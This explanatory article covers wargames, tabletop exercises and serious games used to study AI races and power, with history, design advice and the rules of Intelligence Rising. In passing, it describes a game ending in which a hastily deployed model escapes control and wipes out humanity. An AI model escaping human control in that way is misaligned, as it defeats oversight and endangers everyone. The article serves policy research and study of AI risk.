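# Wargames, serious games and hackathons for exploring futures of AI and power

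## What wargames, serious games and hackathons are

Wargames, tabletop exercises, serious games and hackathons are ways of exploring a possible future by putting people into it and recording what they decide, argue or build. Armies have used wargames since the early nineteenth century, and strategists and diplomats began using them in the 1950s. Since about 2017, researchers, think tanks, governments and AI companies have used these methods to explore who would hold power over advanced AI, crises that AI sets off or worsens, and AI races, in which companies or states compete to build the most capable AI first.

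Billy Perrigo watched one such game in Paris for TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (August 2025). Twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played Intelligence Rising, in which teams run governments and technology companies competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning an AI system that can do nearly every intellectual task a person can. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the team playing the United States blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator, who leads the game and decides the results of moves, said this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home of the world's most advanced chip factories, and the American team had to keep playing with that higher risk.

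### Five formats

| Format | What people do | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame | Make decisions against or alongside one another in an imagined conflict or contest; the decisions change what happens next | A chain of decisions and consequences |
| Tabletop exercise | Discuss an unfolding scenario in assigned roles, usually for a few hours | Arguments, and gaps that the discussion exposes in plans |
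| Serious game | Play a game made for a purpose beyond entertainment, such as learning, research or planning | Whatever the purpose calls for: decisions, data, trained players |
| Public futures game | Describe online, in their thousands, how they would live and act in a given future | Stories |
| Hackathon | Build or write something on a set theme in a short time, usually for judges | Prototypes and proposals |

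"Serious game" is the broadest of these terms. It covers both wargames and public futures games, which the American game designer Jane McGonigal popularized. A hackathon is a contest but not a game in this sense, because what one team builds doesn't change the situation another team faces.

Peter Perla's standard definition of a wargame, which Rubel's *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (2006) adopts, requires that events and the players' decisions affect each other. American joint military doctrine likewise speaks of people who "make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Appleget, Kline and Burks cite that wording to rebut colleagues in the Department of Defense who think wargames are computer simulations of combat. A wargame needs players, though a computer program may help them.

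Rubel also would not give the results of a discussion presented as a game, which insiders call a BOGSAT ("Bunch of Guys Sitting around a Table"), the same standing as the results of a game. His warning about labels is fair, but tabletop exercises are still worthwhile because discussion can uncover hard facts. In Rubel's own example, a homeland security game, a state emergency agency learned that it had to request federal help formally rather than assume it would arrive.

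Organisers and journalists use the names loosely. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, took members of two House committees through a scenario of AI-backed cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a Taiwan crisis. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) uses "war game" in its headline and "tabletop exercise" directly below. The designers of Intelligence Rising also call it a tabletop exercise, though its moves clearly change what happens next. What the participants' decisions changed is a better guide to the kind of event than its name.

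### The parts of an exercise

Apart from hackathons, most of these exercises have the same few parts. The scenario is the starting situation and the events that the organisers introduce later. Roles define whom the participants act for. Schelling, in *Experimental Games and Bargaining Theory* (online 2011), pointed out that someone playing a country may do what the country would do or what it ought to do. Organisers can easily forget to specify which, and then they will not know afterwards whether they saw a prediction or a recommendation. A move is a decision or action that a player or team commits to in one turn, openly or in secret.

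Adjudication means deciding what follows from the moves. In what Rubel calls rigid assessment, rules, tables and dice settle every result, so nobody in the room can steer the outcome. In free assessment, umpires decide by judgement. They may even work backwards. If the sponsor needs a certain situation by the third turn, the umpires rule that whatever would plausibly lead there has happened. Rubel accepts this for teaching and for finding defects in plans, but not as a way to see who would win.

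Play is followed by a debrief. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes an early AI role-play in which the organisers reveal whatever had stayed hidden, and the players say what surprised them and record any rulings they disagree with. Recording disagreements matters most when one facilitator's view of the world has decided everything. An after-action report then describes one or more runs (a run is one group playing the game through once) and gives the organisers' conclusions. A list of simulated events is worth nothing on its own because none of them happened, so Rubel wants the report to trace each event back to the player decisions and umpire rulings that led to it.

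### From the Kriegsspiel to AI games

In the early 1800s the Prussian staff officer Georg von Reisswitz introduced fellow officers to his Kriegsspiel, in which players laid metal bars across maps to mark troop positions. One general supposedly exclaimed, "This is not a game! This is training for war!", according to Play the Past's *War, What is it Good For?*. Wong's *Interwar-Period Gaming Today for Conflicts Tomorrow* recounts that Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian and German general staff from 1857 to 1888, trained officers with wargames, and that German officers later passed the practice on to Japan.

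Exercises about AI owe more to the games of the 1950s, in which players began to make political decisions. Two divisions of RAND, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, each built a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reconstructs both from the archives. RAND's mathematicians hoped to build a device that could test strategies. Their players jointly managed nineteen countries with five-commodity economies under fixed rules. A table listed the effects of a hydrogen bomb attack, and in one line the target lost half its capital and 30 per cent of its population.

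Social scientists in the same building thought the design ridiculous. In their own game, regional specialists played governments and could attempt anything the referees did not find unreasonable. The Soviet and European teams had to act as they believed their governments would, while the American team could try whatever strategy it judged best. A "Committee on Nature" introduced events outside any government's control, such as famines, inventions and the deaths of important people. They played four rounds between February 1955 and April 1956. Thirteen people, including three senior diplomats, spent nearly all their working time for a month on the last round.

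The mathematicians' game went nuclear several times, while the social scientists' game never did. In one round of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union opened with hydrogen bombs, and the third player, a synthetic Middle East, then occupied them both.

The social scientists' design was the one that spread. A diplomat who had played in the fourth round recommended it to the State Department, and a RAND researcher on leave took it to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. By the early 1960s, officials in Washington were playing crisis games with a red team, a blue team and a control team that fed both sides misinformation to provoke them. A 1964 RAND memorandum described the cost of such games as moderate compared with other research techniques. Some of the games look farsighted now. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, players of a 1962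 game on Vietnam concluded that American troops, once sent into such a situation, "will be there for some time", two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident. Such stories deserve some caution, because people are more likely to retell the games that came true.

Scenario planning, the practice of writing out several plausible futures, developed alongside wargames, partly at RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces it to strategists of the 1960s such as RAND's Herman Kahn. The oil company Shell then made it famous by using it to come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. Business schools and strategy departments adopted the method, which was far easier to take up than a month-long game because it needs no opposing team.

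AI came late to all this. Avin and colleagues, writing for a conference in February 2020, stated that nobody had yet used role-play to study AI futures. They had by then spent two years on theirs and held more than 30 events with between 3 and 70 participants, which puts the start at around the end of 2017; the later paper dates the game's origin to 2018. It became Intelligence Rising, and other organisations followed with games of their own:

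- In January 2022 CNAS (2022), a Washington think tank, published a strategy game about competition over semiconductors, the chips on which AI depends.
- In the same year Jake Sullivan, then US National Security Adviser, began a classified planning process for the arrival of AGI. He told TIME that officials from several departments played out American and Chinese moves against each other in the White House Situation Room.
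- From August 2023 to November 2024 Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, in *AI GONE AWRY Game*, had participants from government, the military, industry and academia decide how to use a new AI tool as tension over Taiwan rose.

### The argument for playing

Thomas Schelling gave the classic answer to why people should run a game when one well-read analyst could write the whole thing down. He was an economist who took part in RAND's debates about crisis games and later won a Nobel prize. His answer appears in a 1987 essay, "The Role of War Games and Exercises", which Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020) quotes at length. He first conceded that games motivate people, help them memorise terrain, and let them try out policies they would not yet dare to propose. None of this, he wrote, gives a reason why ordinary analysis could not in principle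 reach the same insights.

Thomas Schelling called it an "impossibility theorem" that nobody, however rigorous the analysis, can "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". An analyst who imagines the enemy's reply is limited to what he can think of himself. In a wargame, an opposing player can think of other replies and has a reason to look for the most damaging one.

A participant in the Washington games gave WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, a good example. American, British, French and German players were testing an agreed procedure that divided a crisis into three stages, with decisions fixed in advance for each. After two and a half days, they all realized that they were using the same arguments as before to dispute which stage they were in, instead of what to do next. The people who had drafted the procedure had evidently missed this problem, though it seems obvious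 in hindsight.

Schelling's theorem applies to a group as well as to one person, so a possibility that would occur to nobody present will not come up. Perla and McGrady (2011), in *Why Wargaming Works*, make this point about military games, where even expert opponents are limited by their own view of the world. They doubt that designers of a game about the Iraq war would have thought, or dared, to include anything like the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. This is a reason to include varied players.

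Perla and McGrady argue that games work because of how they affect players, and call a game a "story-living" experience. The designers supply part of the story, and the players make up the rest by acting and explaining themselves to one another, then face the consequences. Drawing on psychology, Perla and McGrady hold that a reader briefly believes everything in a story before a slower process sorts out the fiction. Players suspend disbelief twice, first when they enter a role and again when they use it to continue the story, so the experience stays with them in a way that a briefing paper or planning session does not.

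This is a weak theory of the mind. The main experiment behind it found that students took longer to confirm that George Washington was the first US president after reading a suspenseful account of his election, and Perla and McGrady admit that it "doesn't prove much". One step in the theory also looks doubtful. By their own account, the need to act on information triggers the slower checking, which should make players more sceptical than readers. The players' testimony is better evidence. A RAND colleague recalled that people who had called for bold policies in print became cautious once they held office in the social scientists' game, and that they judged real foreign policy differently afterwards.

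Perla and McGrady say that a persuasive game can convince people of something false. In June 2001, former senator Sam Nunn played the president in Dark Winter, a game about a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed a transmission rate of one to ten, which Perla and McGrady consider far too high and which made the epidemic practically unstoppable. Partly because of the game, Nunn later told Congress that the country was unprepared. Games also have a mixed record of success. US Navy games of the 1920s and 1930s helped train the commanders who won the Pacific war, but a federal disaster game in July 2004 did little to improve the response to Hurricane Katrina a year later.

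### The doubt about what a game proves

One objection to all this is that a game shows only what these players did under these rules. RAND's staff were already arguing over it in 1964, when Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones exchanged drafts on the strengths and weaknesses of crisis games. Levine republished the exchange in 1991 because he thought the issues were still open (A Horse of Peas, *Crisis Games and RAND*, 2007).

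RAND's two Cold War Games show how much the design can matter. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint of players in the social scientists' game to its realism, which made them feel the weight of their decisions. That may well be right, but the comparison cannot establish it, because the two games had different players, rules and degrees of secrecy. The paper also acknowledges that players in the mathematicians' game may not have taken it seriously or may have been testing its limits. Still, anyone who had seen only one of the games would have come away with a confident idea of how nuclear crises go, and a quite different one depending on which game it was.

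Rubel makes the objection most carefully, arguing that wargames suit problems whose important elements nobody understands well enough to define, and that the knowledge they produce is equally imprecise. He calls this knowledge "indicative", meaning that a game can point to possibilities and likely causal links. Most games are also played only once, so there are no other runs to correct a freak result. In one teaching game, a small fleet crushed a larger one through five lucky rolls in a row, at odds of about three in ten thousand.

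Sometimes a game's organisers cause the result they report. In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, a small cell stood in for the national leadership, and the game's directors pressed it to decide fast and aggressively. This left the commanders below it free to strike first, and they won overwhelmingly. The organisers concluded that fast, networked command was a very good thing. Rubel rejects that conclusion because no real government would have behaved like that cell.

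The Paris game's scenario ended in 2027, when one team deployed a model without being sure it was safe, and the model escaped control and wiped out humanity. TIME notes that the rules build in the designers' view that very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and is highly likely to be dangerous. The extinction was therefore largely a ruling based on that view. The players' conduct leading up to it is the part worth studying, though it came from twelve people on one day. They distrusted one another and put nothing into safety research when human-level AI came within reach.

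### Games, forecasts and written scenarios

The embargo in Paris also shows how a game differs from its two closest alternatives, forecasts and scenarios. A forecaster would estimate a probability, such as a 15 per cent chance that China invades Taiwan within two years of a total ban on chip exports. One forecast proves little, but over many questions anyone can check whether the events a forecaster gives a 15 per cent chance happen about 15 per cent of the time. A scenario writer would tell the story of the ban and its consequences. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe scenarios as preparation for futures that are plausible but not necessarily likely, so a scenario doesn't fail just because it doesn't come true. Its weakness is that one author or team chooses every side's moves, with no separate players who can refuse to go along.

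In the game, the American team imposed the ban before it knew the answer, which someone else then supplied. The result is a sequence of events with the reasons people gave for each step, but without a probability. It may not be the most likely sequence. Avin and colleagues suggested to their players that one action in ten should be something they gave only a 10 per cent chance.

How often something happens in repeated wargames is not the probability that it would happen in reality. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 games from between 1958 and 1972, most of whose players were diplomats, officers and nuclear strategists, and found that the players used nuclear weapons in two. This is some evidence of how reluctant such people were to use them in those scenarios and with colleagues watching, but it doesn't show that a real crisis had an 8 per cent chance of going nuclear.

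## Choosing the question and the kind of exercise

An exercise about AI usually starts from a worry, for example that a company will lose control of its own system or that China will reach AGI first. To turn the worry into something people can play, the organiser has to settle who must make a decision, what they know at that moment and who might get in their way. "We are not ready for AGI" could become "A minister learns on a Friday evening that a company has built AGI and will announce it on Monday. What does she try to do before then, and who can stop her?"

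Elizabeth Bartels, then a game designer at RAND, gives good advice to people who commission games in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016). She recommends wargames for problems that depend on human decisions in a conflict, and suggests playing them early, while the nature of the problem is still unclear. Once sponsors are fairly sure of their approach, new ideas from a game come too late to change it. She also expects broad questions to produce topics for further study and narrow questions to produce specific hypotheses, so sponsors should tell the designer which they want.

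### Questions a game cannot answer

Bartels's rule of thumb is that a wargame is not the best approach to a question whose answer is a number. Much of what people most want to know about AI is a question of this kind.

A game can't predict when AGI will arrive, because the designers' rules or the facilitator determine when it arrives in the game. Games also can't estimate the probability that an AI company will seize power, since the share of games in which one does depends on how easy the organisers made it. A game can't establish whether a method for controlling advanced AI would work, because someone has to rule that it does or doesn't. Bartels (2017) similarly says in *Adding Shots on Target* that games can't credibly predict how a new weapon will perform.

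All of these can still go into a game as assumptions. An organiser can assume that the control method fails and ask who would notice and whether the company's rivals would stop too, but can't use the game to find out whether the method will fail.

A game can improve a quantitative model. Bartels describes a RAND team that had sketched a game-theoretic model of how a conflict in space might escalate. Before paying to program thousands of cases, the team had experts play a short manual game to see whether people behaved as the model predicted. As predicted, the players escalated out of a need to "appear strong". But they also took actions purely to signal their intentions, and the team realised it had to add these to the model.

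### Bartels's four types of policy game

In 2020 Bartels sorted games that inform policy into four types, summarised by Gruetzemacher and colleagues: system exploration, alternative conditions, innovation and evaluation. Organisers need to write down different things for each type, so it helps to choose one before designing the game.

System exploration games draw out what experts believe about a problem and how it may develop. A likely example is the exercise behind CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. In spring 2025, CIGI, a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought together people from government, academia and business for a full day. Organizers of such games should record participants' reasons, especially where two experts disagree about what causes what. Participants should write down their views before and after play. Bartels also wants a record of what the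 designers expected, because a surprise may show that the game's model was wrong rather than the players'.

An organiser who wants to know whether a circumstance matters can run an alternative conditions game, changing that circumstance and comparing what people decide. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) applied this approach to three language models, which played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with more than 300 turns. In some scenarios, a leader who backed down could lose allies; in others, the two sides competed for resources against a deadline or feared a first strike. Organisers of such a series need to measure the same things in the same way each time, such as the most violent step each side took, and log everything else that changed. Bartels warns that designers who return to a game after a year tend to alter the players, scenario and rules together, which makes the runs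 hard to compare. The nuclear tournament avoided much of this problem, but its 21 games were spread over several scenarios and three pairs of rivals, leaving few for any one comparison. The games are also evidence about those models, not about human leaders.

Players in innovation games look for options that break with current practice. Suppose the United States and China both want to pause AI development, but neither can check what is running in the other's data centres. The organisers could ask both teams to find a way to verify a pause, with engineers present to say what could be built. War on the Rocks describes military games of this kind, in which future users and technology developers work out together what capabilities they want. The record should include the proposals that players dropped and their objection to each, because a small change might make one workable.

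In an evaluation game, the organiser judges what participants do against a standard. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a US-led project to build AGI keep crisis plans about as detailed as the American plan for nuclear war. One plan would cover an adversary's threat to attack the project, and another would cover an internal coup by the few people overseeing the AI. An organiser could give the project's staff the coup plan, simulate a coup and check whether the staff follow the plan and whether it works. The organiser would need a written standard before play starts, such as "the oversight board learns of the coup within an hour", and a log of who did what and when.

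An exploration should come before an evaluation when people disagree about what the problem is, as they often do in social policy. Sponsors may prefer to start with an evaluation because it gives them a verdict, but *Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) notes, in a discussion of computer simulations for policy, that evaluation "presupposes a fixed problem definition". For example, a government that scores its officials on stopping a rogue AI company has already decided that stopping it is the aim. If half the cabinet would rather nationalise the company, the government should explore that disagreement first.

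### Time, cost and detail

The main resource most exercises need is people's time. A four-hour tabletop exercise with twelve players takes 48 person-hours. A wargame with thirty players over three eight-hour days takes 720, and the month-long last round of the RAND social scientists' Cold War game must have taken around 2,000.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues distinguish decision games, tabletop exercises and multi-day games. In a decision game, players face one situation and must decide at once. The table adds the two formats that work differently. Its entries describe typical events, and individual events vary a good deal.

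| Format | Usual length | Main costs | Detail | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision game | One or two hours | A short briefing and a facilitator; cheap to repeat | One decision and the reasons for it | Comparing how many people answer the same dilemma |
| Tabletop exercise | A few hours, at most a day | Weeks of preparation; finding a date for senior people | Who would do what, in outline | Finding gaps in plans and legal powers |
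| Wargame of several days | Two days or more | Months of preparation; staff to run it; players away from their jobs | Long chains of move and reply | Conflicts in which each side adapts to the other |
| Public futures game | Days or weeks, online | A website, publicity and moderators; little for each extra player | Thousands of personal accounts, little on any single decision | Learning how a future might affect ordinary life |
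| Hackathon | A day or a weekend | Mentors, judges and prizes | One idea worked out closely, with no opponent to attack it | Producing tools and proposals |

A longer game adds detail only about the things it is built around. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that players of Intelligence Rising often raise topics the game can't explore closely because it focuses on strategy. A longer game is worth paying for when later decisions depend on earlier ones. If the sponsor only wants to know whether officials would order a company to switch off a model, they will probably learn more from ten decision games with different officials than from one long wargame.

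### Who should play

Serving officials know which department has to sign what, and which powers exist only on paper. They are also the people who will have to act in a real crisis, and Bartels thinks players learn more from a game than anyone who reads the report. Officials are less reliable as stand-ins for the politicians above them. A deputy who plays the president has to guess what the president would do, and may choose the answer that will most impress colleagues in the room.

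Technical experts can judge whether a stolen AI model would run on the thief's computers, but that expertise doesn't help them predict how a frightened cabinet would behave. They are often more useful as advisers to the facilitator than on a team, because they can then rule out impossible moves without having to play a foreign minister. Experts on AI disagree widely about what future systems will do, though, and players can end up treating a single adviser's opinion as fact.

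Company staff know how their firm makes decisions and how quickly it can shut a system down. Some companies now hold their own exercises. Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI executives were preparing for the aftermath of a disaster. According to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), they were rehearsing how the public and Washington might turn on them, most likely after a cyberattack that knocks out something like banking or the internet. If only executives play, the public's anger is represented only as executives imagine it. In a government-run game, company staff have trade secrets to protect and a reason to steer the conclusions away from regulation.

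Members of the public can say how they would live with a technology and what they would refuse to accept, but organisers seldom ask them. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, cites an analysis of 87 games about the life sciences, none of which dealt with how to plan or design research. Britain's Government Office for Science did consult the public for its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, commissioning a study of how people saw the written scenarios. The public can't show what a government would do with secret intelligence, and volunteers in an online game are not a representative sample.

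People can also play someone else's role. Bartels recommends this for learning, because an official who has played a company's chief executive comes to understand the company's problems. If the sponsor wants to know how the real organisations would behave, people should play their own roles.

### Writing a scenario instead

Some questions don't need players. In October 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the written forecast *AI 2027*, proposed a test that takes fewer resources than a game. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges anyone with a policy for advanced AI to write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether every actor is already doing what best serves its interests. If no such story works, there is reason to doubt the policy.

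The post lists six weaknesses that this can expose. A proposal may be an "applause light", an appeal to values nobody opposes, such as "democratic, multinational development of AGI", which sounds fine until someone has to describe it. It may rest on a bad analogy, as when a government plans to retrain workers for jobs that AGI can do as well. Its proponents may not have examined its consequences. The group makes this complaint about "beat China" as a goal, since few people say what the winner would do next. A proposal may also assume that countries will keep an agreement they have strong reasons to break, contradict itself, or miss the main problem. The group found a contradiction in its own plan for its next scenario, in which the United States and China would agree on a pause. Much of the technology to verify a pause didn't exist, so the group went back and added a crash programme to develop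 it.

Passing the test is not enough to justify a policy. The group compares the test to requiring a blueprint from a builder who bids for a contract. It also names four drawbacks. Readers get stuck on details that don't matter, busy policymakers have more to read, and the writer may become confident without having resolved the confusing parts. The group worries most that people will anchor on one future, because vividly imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

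Another difficulty is that the writer chooses the world in which the policy is tested. The post finds that legal liability for AI companies does little in the world of *AI 2027*, where two companies are racing and one may be about to lose control of its AI. Liability could matter a lot in a world where the main danger is criminals misusing AI. The AI Futures Project accepts this and says the method works best on grand plans. For a smaller measure, it suggests finding a future in which the measure makes a difference, then asking how much one had to change the story to get there.

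Written scenarios can also cover many more futures than games can. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reduced 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI has automated AI research. These allow 512 combinations, too many to play as games, which the team cut and grouped into about ten scenarios. Policymakers can then judge a strategy against several of these futures, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, which updates the earlier British set, describes five futures and leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see how it fares in each.

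A game is better when the plan depends on people who might refuse to cooperate, such as a Chinese government asked to sign a treaty. The AI Futures Project values its own tabletop exercise for this reason, and claims that the resulting scenarios are "roughly in equilibrium" because each participant pursues their role's interests. That claim seems too generous, since players have only a few minutes for each move. One reader of the post also doubted that real leaders follow their countries' interests, citing Donald Trump. But players can at least act out of pride or make a mistake that the author didn't plan.

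Organisers can combine the two. The European Commission's Scenario Exploration System is a game that takes policymakers through alternative futures in under three hours (Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues, 2019). For a new policy, a good order is to write a one-page story first, which takes an afternoon, and then bring in players only for the step where the story depends on somebody else's consent.

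### A worked example: one company's secret lead

Suppose a government wants to know what it would do if one company secretly gained a large lead in AI. Forecasters can estimate how likely such a lead is without a game, and engineers can study whether chip orders or electricity use would reveal it. A game can explore how officials would act on the evidence they had.

The organisers have to define "large". They could start with the Centre for Future Generations' definition of a clear front-runner, a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The Centre thinks such a lead could give the company more time for safety work and make it easier for governments to intervene. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* warns that extremely powerful AI could concentrate power in the few people who oversee it. The scenario should leave both possibilities open, because the officials will have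 little left to decide if the briefing describes the chief executive as a would-be dictator.

The secrecy matters even more, because a facilitator who opens by announcing the company's lead spares the officials their hardest task, deciding whether to believe in it. The officials should start with ambiguous evidence, perhaps an employee's complaint and an unusually large order for chips. The question then becomes: "A government has credible but incomplete evidence that a company on its territory is a year ahead. What does it do in the first week, under which legal powers, and what does it find it cannot do?"

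This question calls for a system exploration, and the best format is a tabletop exercise of about four hours. An evaluation game needs a standard to apply, and there is none because the government has no agreed plan. A decision game would be too short for the evidence to build up, and a wargame of several days would be expensive before anyone knows which disputes matter. A public futures game would suit the later question of how people would react if the secret came out, and a hackathon could produce tools for detecting a lead.

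Officials from the security services, the competition authority, the technology ministry and the head of government's office should play themselves. In another room, two or three former employees of AI companies should play the company and decide what to reveal and whether to lie. Current employees know more, but they would go back to work knowing how the government would act against their employer. The company team's choices add a welcome element of wargaming. A technical adviser can help the facilitator decide what the company's AI can do.

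Before play, each official writes down what they expect the government to do and who has the authority to do it. During play, a note-taker records when each official starts to believe the evidence, which options they reject and why, and every legal power anyone cites, so that lawyers can check afterwards whether it exists. If the officials spend most of the four hours arguing about whether the lead is real, the government should work on its powers to inspect companies before it holds another exercise. If they agree quickly and act, the next run could make the company foreign and keep everything else the same.

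## Designing a game about an AI race

In an AI race, each side's best move depends on what its rivals are doing, which it usually can't see. A game about such a race therefore needs opposing teams, and rules for what happens when their plans conflict. The rules reflect the designer's beliefs about AI. If a government can act only twice every two years, for example, the designer has assumed that governments are slow.

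Intelligence Rising has the best-documented rules, though it began with almost none. In 2017 Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) joined a three-person role-play about AI in Oxford, which "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*. For the next two years he and his colleagues ran free-form games. Players took roles ranging from defence officials to campaigners and could attempt anything, and the facilitator decided the outcome. Avin and his colleagues found that the stories varied too much to show patterns and depended heavily on the facilitator's own view of the world.

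At a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019, the designers gave the game fixed teams and rules. According to CSER, this made exercises more consistent, let a wider range of people take part and required less expertise from the facilitator. There are still free-form versions for large groups, AI researchers and senior decision makers.

### Who gets a team

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies, originally Alphabet (Google's parent) and Tencent. In the version that Avin and colleagues describe, each team had two players with different roles, so teammates could disagree. Each government team had a president and a defence chief, and each company team had a chief executive and a head of the AI laboratory.

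Having only four teams implies that very few organisations will decide how AI develops. The designers had some evidence for this from their free-form games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recall that teams that could neither build advanced AI nor govern those who did had little to do and seldom changed the outcome. The entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix had the same problem with The Endgame, in which about forty people play everyone from OpenAI to "the public". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer's critique of a test run in Berkeley, mentions that players on the European Union team in an earlier version apparently found little to do.

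This evidence is partly circular, because anyone who can't build AGI will look unimportant in a game about who builds it first. According to the same critique, a game with only two states may presuppose a conflict between them, and it would be better to include several powers whose alliances can shift. The choice of companies is also dated. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that start-ups, which their game treated as outside shocks, came to lead the field. They had made Microsoft a playable company mainly because it invested a billion dollars in OpenAI in 2019.

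### What happens in a turn

Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. The teams negotiate, and then each team commits to its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together. This reflects how governments and companies have to act before they know their rivals' plans. If the teams moved one after another, the last team would have the unrealistic advantage of knowing what all the others had done.

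Each team gets two policy actions a turn. An action can be anything the players think of, such as a law, a bribe or a naval blockade. The limit creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy", in which leaders can deal with only a few things at once. A government makes ten big decisions over five turns, which represent ten years. An American team that uses one action to try to win the next election has only one left that turn for everything else.

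*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the slide deck that introduces players to the game, requires at least one of each team's two actions to be public. Teams may keep the other action and their research secret, so a company can sign a treaty and secretly break it.

Suppose the Chinese team publicly proposes joint research on AI safety and secretly tries to break into Alphabet's network. Alphabet publicly opens a laboratory in Europe and secretly starts research it had promised not to do. The facilitator rolls dice to decide whether the break-in succeeds. If it does, the facilitator tells only the Chinese team what Alphabet is researching. In the next round of talks, Alphabet's players then discuss the safety proposal with a team that knows about their secret research and has a reason to hide that it knows.

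### Researchers and the technology tree

Every turn, teams also assign their "AI talent" to basic research or products. Talent was originally a count of researchers, but later versions also include data and computing power. In the early rules, the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent on a project.

The technology tree, a chart in which earlier discoveries unlock later ones, determines what a team can research. The first tree had so many branches that players chose at random, took the first acceptable option or fixed on one distant goal. Avin and colleagues suspected that real laboratories might face the same difficulty if AI begins to speed up its own development, but they still cut the tree to two lanes for the online version. One lane covers AI that uses language and models the world. The other covers systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) in increasingly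 complex environments.

The fourth and last level makes possible two kinds of "radically transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes life as much as farming or the steam engine did. One is AGI, which in this game means a system that pursues goals on its own. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a wide collection of specialised systems that together can do as much as an AGI.

Each discovery is a card that changes a team's resources. In the slides, an early language model adds one unit of talent, a text-completion product adds to the budget, and automated propaganda adds to soft power. A team that gets ahead in research therefore attracts researchers, who help it get further ahead. The designers had seen this happen at DeepMind around 2019. They later saw computing power become the main source of advantage, and at a participant's request they built a separate mechanism for it.

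Real companies have to decide how much to spend without knowing whether the next step exists, a large uncertainty that the tree leaves out. Players know from the start that AGI is possible and that research will lead to it, because building it safely is one of the ways to win.

The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, because they wanted players to consider that AI might arrive sooner than the players thought, and because a game set in 2050 would have needed an invented political world. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the accelerated schedule later proved more accurate than their own estimates. This was partly luck, and it doesn't show that the later levels of the tree are right.

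### Power, stability and winning

Four numbers describe what a team can do. Hard power is military force, soft power covers persuasion and legislation, cyber power covers hacking and defence against it, and the budget pays for talent or more of the other three. The facilitator uses these numbers to decide the outcomes of policy actions, so a team with strong cyber power is more likely to get away with a theft.

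All players share a fifth number, global stability. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, it starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. New AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation, which reduce stability unless a player spends actions on them. The designers meant companies to race ahead and leave governments to deal with the consequences, unless the governments took precautions early. Their later finding that governments react too slowly is therefore partly a result of how they designed the game.

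Several smaller rules deal with politics and trust:

| Rule | What it represents |
|---|---|
| The United States holds an election every two turns. A die decides it, adjusted for things like unrest, the economy and foreign interference | A new president may abandon the last one's agreements |
| An American attempt to nationalise a company has to pass an extra check | Opposition in Congress, or a challenge in court |
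| The facilitator may ask each party to a treaty, in secret, whether it complies. The more effort went into verification, the harder it is to cheat | A treaty is only as good as its inspections |
| Each team that builds transformative AI rolls separately for safety | Nobody can be certain beforehand that the system is safe |

A team wins if it safely develops either kind of transformative AI. It also wins if one of its four powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, which gives the other teams two years to catch up or attack. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or any team builds transformative AI without sufficient safety measures. The designers added these conditions when they moved the game online in 2020.

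In 2023 the game's designers introduced a policy tree, based on the growing research into how governments might regulate the most advanced AI. Until then, players had to make up policies on the spot, and those on government teams often couldn't think of effective ones. Ready-made policies should help, though they may also discourage players from looking for policies the researchers missed. Gruetzemacher and colleagues leave games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so their findings come from 43 games in which government teams had to improvise.

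### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercise moves much faster. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes an afternoon game with about a dozen players. One played the US president, another played the president's chief of staff, and one man represented the whole AI safety community. A facilitator from the project led the game, and each 30-minute round represented a few months.

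The game's pace of AI progress comes from the project's forecast *AI 2027*, in which AI systems become better than the best human researchers at building their successors, and superhuman AI exists by the end of 2027. No team has to discover anything for this to happen, so players can spend their time deciding what to do about the technology, but they learn little about whether competition would make it arrive sooner.

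The length of a round also affects how governments perform. A law that takes a year to pass fits into one turn of Intelligence Rising. The same law would take four of the AI Futures exercise's three-month rounds, and the AI would improve in each. An official who played only the second game could easily conclude that legislation is hopeless, but that conclusion depends on *AI 2027* being right about how fast AI will improve.

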